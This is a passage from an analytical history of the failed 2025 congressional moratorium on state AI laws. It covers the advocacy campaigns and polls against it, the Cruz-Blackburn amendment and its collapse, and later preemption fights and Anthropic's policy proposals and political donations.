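Safety organizations worried most about how the moratorium would affect laws on frontier models, though few such laws existed yet. Haykel warned that both the House and Senate versions would curb state laws imposing design, documentation or performance requirements on these models. His examples were California's SB 1047, which had been vetoed, and New York's RAISE Act, which was still a bill.

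General laws could not easily have filled this gap. No ordinary statute requires a developer to check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and liability after a catastrophe would come too late to prevent it. To address this kind of risk, a state would have needed an AI-specific law, which the moratorium ruled out.

Within about a year of the Senate vote, California had enacted SB 53, New York had enacted the RAISE Act and Illinois had passed SB 315. All three are transparency laws for frontier developers, and Anthropic supported them. Under the House text, states probably could not have enforced any of them before 2035. The safety organizations were right to think that the moratorium would affect frontier AI mainly through its effect on future laws.

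Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute said that if the moratorium passed, AI companies would have fewer rules to follow than "a nail salon in D.C." (*Senate Rejects Ban on AI Regulation*, Future of Life Institute, 2025). This exaggerates, because general laws would still have applied to AI companies. The comparison is closer to the truth for industry-specific rules, which nail salons have and AI developers mostly did not.

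### The campaigns

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which published Haykel's paper, did much of the organizing. It helped assemble the 260 state legislators who wrote to Congress. According to MacKenzie's *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*, they included 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, and a Republican from South Carolina and a Democrat from South Dakota led the effort. ARI also brought together more than 130 advocacy groups. In the week before the vote, it held a press conference at which Republican state lawmakers spoke against the moratorium, according to MacKenzie's *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill*. Republicans were the obvious audience because the budget bill could pass without Democratic votes.

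With Public Citizen and Accountable Tech, a group critical of large technology companies, ARI also collected more than 25,000 petitions from voters. In *Coalition Petition Effort Opposes State AI Law Preemption*, MacKenzie cited a survey in which 81 percent of voters agreed that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". That question was leading. A Pew Research survey, also cited there, is better evidence of public opinion. It found that three times as many American adults feared the government would do too little to regulate AI as feared it would do too much.

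Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, emphasized harms that people were already suffering. In a statement supporting the legislators' letter, Adam Billen, its vice president of public policy, warned that wiping out state laws would leave millions exposed to deepfake pornography and AI-driven fraud. The warning applied more to the Senate version than to the House version, which had exempted criminal penalties.

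Billen also suspected that the industry wanted to move the issue to Congress because it could stall legislation there. Encode (2025) still opposed the moratorium after the Senate rewrote the text in late June, and it helped lead a joint letter from more than 140 organizations. Encode argued that a state accepting any of the new money would still put its whole BEAD grant at risk, although the Center for American Progress thought the rewrite had mostly fixed that problem. The Center for AI Safety, which reported on the dispute in its newsletter without taking a position, also thought the rewrite had made the moratorium much weaker.

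Encode had other objections that did not depend on the size of the grants. Small states might not be able to afford the lawsuits the provision invited. The provision would also have given states an incentive to let private citizens sue under every new AI law, presumably because it restricted enforcement by the states themselves. Those private suits could have increased legal risks for companies that wanted to reduce them.

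The Future of Life Institute released a video advertisement against preemption shortly before the vote. After the Senate struck the moratorium, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, called it a "Big Tech power grab" and cited the margin as proof of massive bipartisan opposition, though the margin overstated that opposition.

### A disagreement about preemption itself

The opponents all wanted to defeat the moratorium but disagreed on whether Congress should ever override state AI laws. Brad Carson, ARI's president, said there was "room for a debate" about preempting a targeted set of state laws if Congress also passed a federal framework. Haykel wrote that preemption was "not necessarily harmful" and could spare startups high compliance costs, but he objected to this version because it was so broad and offered nothing in return.

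Accountable Tech rejected any such bargain. Its campaign director, Alison Rice, said in the announcement launching its joint petition with ARI that a prohibition on state regulation "for a day or a decade" would work against consumers.

EPIC (2025), a privacy organization, rejected the Cruz-Blackburn compromise amendment the day it appeared. The amendment exempted certain laws, such as those protecting artists' voices, but only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. EPIC argued that states might therefore still be unable to enforce the laws the amendment was meant to save. A ban on cloning a singer's voice, for example, burdens companies that sell voice-cloning software, and courts would have had to decide whether that burden was too great.

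Some opponents of the moratorium also saw Amodei's alternative as a threat. A commentary in Tech Policy Press argued that disclosure was necessary but far from enough, and called for bans on some kinds of AI. It warned that a transparency mandate like Amodei's could undermine the stronger rules that states were writing. The risk is real if a federal disclosure law replaces state laws on other subjects, such as privacy or hiring, but much smaller if it replaces only state disclosure rules for frontier models, which is roughly what Amodei had in mind.

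### From transparency to binding rules

Anthropic had not always welcomed state legislation. Amodei had mixed feelings about SB 1047 because he feared detailed rules written too early would create pointless work and miss the real dangers. He wrote in 2026 that Anthropic had seen this happen with its own voluntary safety policy. SB 53 avoided the problem by requiring disclosure without prescribing particular tests. In December 2025 Anthropic said the law would keep companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as models became more capable or competition intensified, and it again asked for a federal version.

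By June 2026 Amodei no longer thought disclosure was enough. He argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency had been the right policy while the risks were unclear, because it would produce the evidence for better-targeted laws later. Thierer's case for a learning period was similar, but he wanted states to hold back while everyone learned, whereas Amodei wanted companies to disclose what they were learning. Amodei thought the evidence had now arrived. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser.

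Amodei based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified third parties would test the most powerful AI models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. If a model posed unacceptable risks, the government could block its release or have it withdrawn.

Anthropic's accompanying proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations by developers with more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. Anthropic now set stricter conditions for preemption than it had in 2025. It opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed a federal law at least as strong as its own proposal. Even then, it wanted preemption to be "surgical", leaving states free to regulate matters outside the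 federal law, such as child safety and consumer protection.

The new proposal also revived the charge of regulatory capture. *Anthropic Armageddon*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, argued that only rich companies could afford independent testing and that restrictions on open-source models would hurt smaller firms. The thresholds mostly answer the objection about cost, since any company large enough to be covered could pay for an evaluation. They don't fully answer the one about open-source models, because even a small startup that builds its product on a large company's free model would lose access to that model if the government blocked its release.

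### Public First Action

Anthropic began funding political advocacy on the issue in February 2026, when it gave $20 million to Public First Action. Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and ARI's Brad Carson, founded the nonprofit. According to Anthropic (2026), the group's priorities included transparency rules for AI developers and opposition to preemption unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. Its affiliated super PACs, the Public First network, compete with Leading the Future.

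Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, a quarter of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The organizers attributed the surge to a backlash against the pro-AI super PACs. Anthropic had given $20 million by then, so at least three quarters of the money came from other donors. On 21 July Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million, bringing its total to $40 million.

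Anthropic said neither gift could be used to influence any candidate's election. The restriction probably matters less than it seems to, because when Anthropic's money pays for policy advertising, other donors' money is freed for campaigns. A week after the first gift, Public First Action's Democratic arm was spending $450,000 to support Alex Bores, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reported that Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC in May, and that this money could go to campaigns.

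Sledge calculated that the two networks together spent $21.3 million for or against Bores. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million of that by Citation Needed's count, so Bores's defenders in the Public First network seem to have outspent his attackers.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) criticized both camps. The group, which favors stricter limits on money in politics, counted more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors had given to industry-affiliated super PACs and nonprofits before the midterms. It named Anthropic alongside OpenAI and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, and argued that such sums drown out ordinary voters, whichever policy the donors prefer.

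## Children's safety, labor and civil rights groups against it

Most of the organizations that fought the moratorium were advocates for children, workers, renters, musicians or religious conservatives, not AI companies or AI safety groups. They were mainly concerned about harms that were already happening. Between 19 May and 25 June 2025 they sent Congress a series of letters, most with dozens of signers.

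### The letters

Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, led the broadest of the early letters, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), addressed to the House on 19 May. More than 140 organizations signed it, including the National Consumer Law Center and two groups of tech workers, the Alphabet Workers Union at Google's parent company and Amazon Employees for Climate Justice. A lobbyist for those workers' employers was pushing for the moratorium at the time.

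The signers called the provision "total immunity" for AI companies, ignoring its exception for general laws. They argued more convincingly that without AI-specific transparency rules, state officials often couldn't find out how an AI system worked. Officials need that information to enforce a fraud or discrimination law against the system.

On 21 May, the day before the House vote, Common Sense Media (2025), which reviews media and technology for families, published a letter from 77 organizations. It led the letter with Encode, the children's advocacy group Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance. The groups worried most about "hyper-sexualized AI companions", chatbots that play the part of a friend or romantic partner. Demand Progress and its cosigners had already pointed to chatbots that held sexual conversations with minors or encouraged them to hurt themselves, and to deepfake pornography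 of women and girls.

The children's groups had a stronger case on AI companions than on deepfakes. Congress had just passed the Take It Down Act against nonconsensual deepfakes, and the House version of the moratorium exempted state criminal penalties. No comparable federal law covered companions, and many of the state rules were still bills. New York, for instance, was considering requiring chatbot companies to provide suicide hotline information when a conversation turned to self-harm. James Steyer, Common Sense's founder, compared the situation to social media, where he said companies had used children as "guinea pigs" for years before anyone acted.

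The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of over 240 national groups, sent the Senate a letter on 12 June with over 50 signatures, including those of the NAACP and the American Civil Liberties Union. The coalition was concerned about biased automated decisions, such as screening software that had unfairly recommended that landlords turn away qualified Black and Latino renters, and systems that had cut people with disabilities off from public benefits. Demand Progress and its cosigners raised similar concerns about hiring and lending.

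The Leadership Conference's most specific example was facial recognition. Colorado, Washington and Virginia had laws requiring independent tests or accuracy standards, and the coalition feared that police would use untested systems if states couldn't enforce those laws. Six of the seven people then known to have been falsely matched were Black. Seven cases are too few to establish an error rate, but a 2019 federal study had also found significantly more false matches for Black and East Asian faces than for white ones. The moratorium might not have blocked these laws, however. The coalition itself said this depended on "a broad reading" of the text.

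The AFL-CIO (2025), the largest US labor federation, sent its letter on 18 June, and 33 labor organizations signed it. The unions said that secret algorithms set nurses' schedules and patient assignments, putting speed ahead of care, and that employers monitored warehouse workers in bathrooms and even outside work. They said transportation workers faced automation that could remove the human in charge of a vehicle. The unions also objected to AI replacing federal employees, but this had little to do with the moratorium, because a state can't decide how the federal government staffs its agencies.

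The Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, campaigned separately. On 25 June their president, Sean O'Brien, called the moratorium "a disaster for communities and working people" in a letter to senators, Dallas Express reported. The union warned that states would lose oversight of driverless trucks, AI surveillance and "job-killing automation". O'Brien also told Republicans on Fox News that they couldn't claim to believe in states' rights and then give Silicon Valley control.

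The moratorium's exception for general laws offered unions very little. A requirement that trucks carry a human driver only makes sense as a rule about automation, so a state could not have rewritten it to treat AI like everything else. Protecting jobs was an open aim of the Teamsters' campaign, and a supporter of the moratorium could fairly reply that such rules slow down useful technology.

### What the polls asked

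Groups on both sides commissioned polls. Common Sense Media had Echelon Insights survey 1,022 registered voters in mid-May. Fifty-nine percent opposed a budget bill provision that would stop states from regulating AI for ten years, according to its *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban on State AI Laws* (2025). Republicans opposed it by 50 to 31 percent. The 81 percent figure that ARI cited came from a leading question in the same poll. Another question mentioned the risk to children's protections, and 70 percent agreed that Congress should leave state rules alone.

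The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that also opposed the moratorium, used more neutral wording in its poll. On 18 June, it and YouGov asked 763 people who had voted in 2024 whether they supported or opposed legislation to "block states from regulating AI for ten years". *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (Toscano and Bailey, 2025) reported that 55 percent were opposed, 18 percent in favor and 27 percent unsure. Among Trump voters, 44 percent were opposed. The question did not mention the moratorium's exceptions, but it did not include any arguments against the moratorium either.

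A poll sponsored by the trade group TechNet asked a very different question and got a very different result. Morning Consult surveyed 2,065 registered voters on 3 and 4 June, and TechNet published the results as *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025). Asked to choose between a single national policy on AI development and 50 states each mandating their own, 71 percent chose the national policy. Morning Consult then reminded respondents repeatedly that states were considering over 1,000 AI bills, and asked about China and the burden on startups. When it repeated the original question at the end, 76 percent chose the national policy. TechNet's summary gave the 76 percent figure as what voters preferred "after learning about AI development laws".

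TechNet's poll did not ask about a moratorium, and someone who wants one national policy could still oppose ten years without state enforcement or a national policy. In the Echelon poll, 73 percent wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI. The polls are good evidence that voters disliked the moratorium, but weaker evidence of what they would think of preemption paired with a federal standard.

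### Opposition on the right

The Heritage Foundation and many Republican state officials joined the family groups against the moratorium. According to AP's *How a GOP rift over tech regulation doomed a ban on state AI laws*, many conservatives distrusted big technology companies because they believed social media platforms had stifled speech during the pandemic and around elections. These conservatives wanted to beat China in AI but saw no reason to exempt those companies from state law.

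Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, objected that the moratorium could undo a law her legislature had just passed to protect children, which dealt partly with AI. If that happened, she told Woolf in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Texas could do nothing about it until the legislature met again in two years.

In the House, Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia admitted that she had voted for the budget bill without knowing the moratorium was in it. She said she would vote against the bill if the Senate sent it back with the moratorium intact, which was a serious threat because the House had passed the bill by a single vote.

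Republican senators were more divided. Chuck Grassley of Iowa leaned toward the moratorium because he had seen farmers struggle with differing state rules. Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming said she almost always sided with the states, but not on this issue. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina also wanted uniform rules, but he was waiting for Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn to settle whether the text would weaken protections for artists, according to Privacy Daily's *Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won't Impact Tennessee Copyright Law* (2025).

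### The Cruz-Blackburn amendment

Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wanted to protect her state's ELVIS Act, a 2024 law that makes people liable for using AI to imitate someone's voice or likeness without permission. Cruz insisted on 26 June that his text did not affect the act "in any way", but three days later he agreed to change the text.

The resulting amendment, number 2602, halved the moratorium to five years and listed kinds of law that states could still enforce, including common law (the rules that judges develop case by case) and laws on deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the protection of a person's "name, image, voice, or likeness". But the clause covered only law that could address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Senator Cantwell quoted it in a Senate Commerce Committee press release attacking the deal.

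The ELVIS Act was plainly the kind of law the list described, but it was unclear whether the act also had to pass the burden test. In *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary published on the evening of the deal, Arnold and Bullock (2025) concluded that it did. They argued that the comma before the test showed that it applied to the whole list, not only to common law, the last item. They added that a test for common law alone would make little sense, because such general rules rarely burden AI more than anything else.

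If the test applied, the ELVIS Act would probably have failed it. The act almost entirely targets AI systems and their output, so AI companies bear nearly all of the burden. Tennessee could have replied that this burden wasn't "undue", since any law against cloning voices restricts the companies that clone them. But the clause covered burdens that were "undue or disproportionate", so a company would have needed to show only one of the two.

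A coalition of more than 130 organizations said that most laws written in response to AI "burden AI systems by design", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. The groups therefore considered the exemptions empty, since a law specific enough to deal with voice cloning or AI companions was likely to fail the exemption test because of that specificity.

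If the test covered only common law, as the alternative reading held, the amendment would have spared the ELVIS Act but restricted ordinary claims for negligence, fraud and invasion of privacy. Calemine (2025), writing to senators for the AFL-CIO on 30 June, called the amendment "dangerously worse than the original version" because of this new limit. The earlier text had exempted general laws without any burden test, so on either reading the amendment took away something that text had left to the states.

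Senator Cantwell predicted even wider effects. Dozens of state attorneys general were suing Meta over features they said addicted teenagers, and she expected the company to argue that the suit placed an undue burden on its algorithms. She said states and parents would then have to prove the burden acceptable, although the clause didn't specify who had to prove what. She also cited robocalls. Arkansas had restricted automatic dialing for telemarketing since 1981. Because that law treats machines differently from human callers, it might not have counted as generally applicable.

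The sponsors read their amendment differently. Blackburn said at first that it exempted state laws protecting "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals", according to Axios' *Blackburn, Cruz reach AI pause deal* (2025). R Street's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* defended the amendment in more detail, arguing that its list merely clarified that general laws, including common law, had been exempt all along. R Street thought the bigger risk was that states would disguise AI regulation as general law. That could well have happened, but R Street didn't explain what the burden test was for if it did not narrow the exemption.

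The groups whose concerns the deal was meant to address rejected it within a day. Common Sense complained that the senators had written the language "without our input". The Leadership Conference told senators it would count a vote for the amendment against them in its ratings (Montoya-Boyer, *The Leadership Conference Urges Senators to Vote “NO” on Cruz-Blackburn Amendment 2602*).

### How the deal collapsed

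According to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, Blackburn had another reason to compromise, as she reportedly thought a deal would improve the chances of her Kids Online Safety Act, which Cruz's committee handled. On Monday 30 June, advocacy groups sent Arnold and Bullock's analysis to Senate leaders.

Conservative activists began their own campaign that morning. Mike Davis, a lawyer who heads the Article III Project, called Steve Bannon at 8 a.m. and asked for the first hour of Bannon's show, *War Room*. They spent much of the day attacking what they called "AI amnesty" and urging viewers to contact their senators. Davis said 3,000 people made a total of 9,000 contacts. Bannon also spoke to Blackburn, and at about 6 p.m. he announced that she had changed her mind. She confirmed it two hours later, then filed an amendment with Cantwell to remove the moratorium altogether.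 This chronology comes from Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*.

Blackburn said she objected to the wording, which she called "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" (Axios, *Blackburn AI pause deal off*, 2025). On the Senate floor, she said that Congress had failed to pass laws on online privacy and AI imitations of artists, while the states had succeeded (Andrews, *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*).

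People involved disagree about who deserves credit for defeating the moratorium. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) described heavy opposition from state officials, unions, faith groups and more than 100 consumer and children's organizations. Republican staffers and conservative technology lobbyists told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis were entirely responsible. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute largely agreed. His view is somewhat more credible because his own organization had campaigned against the moratorium and could have claimed the credit. But Blackburn's office denied that Bannon had persuaded her.

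The two explanations are compatible. Bannon had thought the matter was settled until Davis told him that the compromise was "actually worse than the original", as unions and consumer groups were also saying. The legal criticism gave Blackburn a reason to withdraw that was consistent with what she had bargained for, and the calls from conservative voters made it safer for her to break with Cruz. Transformer also concluded that a moratorium only on laws about extreme AI risks would have passed. That is plausible, since such a moratorium would not have affected the ELVIS Act, but the Senate never voted on one.

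President Trump's silence probably also helped the opponents. Cruz said that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement", and supporters hoped for a public endorsement that would unite Republicans behind it, but Trump never gave one. Davis said he had texted Trump to urge him to stay neutral, but the only evidence that this made a difference is Davis's own account.

### Why the vote was 99 to 1

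Cruz's opponents needed a majority to strike the moratorium, because a tied vote would have left it in the bill. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted to strike it, they still needed four Republicans. They had Josh Hawley of Missouri, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Blackburn, and Susan Collins of Maine joined them when she cosponsored the amendment that evening. Woolf also counted Ron Johnson of Wisconsin among the rebels. That makes 51 or 52 likely votes, far fewer than the 99 senators who ultimately voted to strike the moratorium.

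Neil Chilson, who had campaigned for the moratorium, explained the difference. He said Republican leaders knew they had lost, so they arranged for everyone to vote for removal, both to reunite the party before the vote on the whole budget bill and to signal that the tally "wasn't the real count". Chilson had an interest in making the defeat look narrow, but the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who was glad to see the moratorium fail, accepted his account in *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*. The account also fits the close vote on the budget bill, which passed by one vote later that day and could have failed if Republicans had quarreled. Thom Tillis, the only senator to vote against removal, seems to have had reasons unrelated to AI.

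Cruz told the Senate that his deal "would have passed easily" if the other side had not backed out, Communications Daily reported. It might have passed, but probably not easily. If Hawley, Paul, Johnson and Collins had all opposed it, the moratorium would have failed even with Blackburn's support. It would also have faced Greene's opposition in the House.

### The letters that followed

The coalition had grown by November 2025, when House Republicans considered adding preemption to the defense bill. More than 250 organizations signed a new letter on 19 November, according to Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025). The AFL-CIO (2025), writing the next day for 64 unions with nearly 15 million members, called it "outrageous" that the industry was trying again after a 99-to-1 defeat.

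The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft, was harder to attack because it offered federal rules and left states free to regulate how companies use AI products. Some 130 groups still opposed it in a letter posted by Check My Ads, an online advertising watchdog. They argued that companies could blur the line between developing AI and using it. Companies do most of their safety work during training, so they could present almost any rule about a chatbot's behavior as a rule about development. Critics of a California bill to keep risky chatbots away from children had already said it would force companies to change how they trained their models. The groups feared the threat of lawsuits over this distinction more than any single ruling, since a state might give up on a law it couldn't afford to defend.
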